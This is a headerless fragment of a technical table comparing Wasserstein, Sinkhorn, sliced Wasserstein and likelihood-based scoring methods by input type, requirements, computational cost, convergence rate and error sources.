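| Wasserstein, order 2 | One | Mean and total variance | $d$ | $1/\sqrt N$ | Generator error, stray samples |
| Exact Wasserstein, order 1 | Batch | Reference samples | $n^2d + n^3\log n$ | $n^{-1/s}$ | Offset from finite samples |
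| Sinkhorn | Batch | Reference samples | $n^2d$, then $n^2$ per round | $1/\sqrt n$ for fixed $\lambda$ | Entropy penalty |
| Sliced Wasserstein | Batch | Reference samples | $Ln(d + \log n)$ | $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt L$ | Shifts that most lines miss |
| Likelihood, autoregressive model or flow | One | Density model | 1 pass | None when scoring | Errors in the density |
| Likelihood, variational autoencoder | One | Encoder and decoder | 2 passes or more | From random codes | Gap in the lower bound |
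| Likelihood, diffusion model | One | Denoising network | Hundreds of passes or more | From random trace estimates | Errors in the learned gradient |
| Average likelihood | Batch | Density model | $n$ times the cost of one input | $1/\sqrt n$ | Errors in the density |
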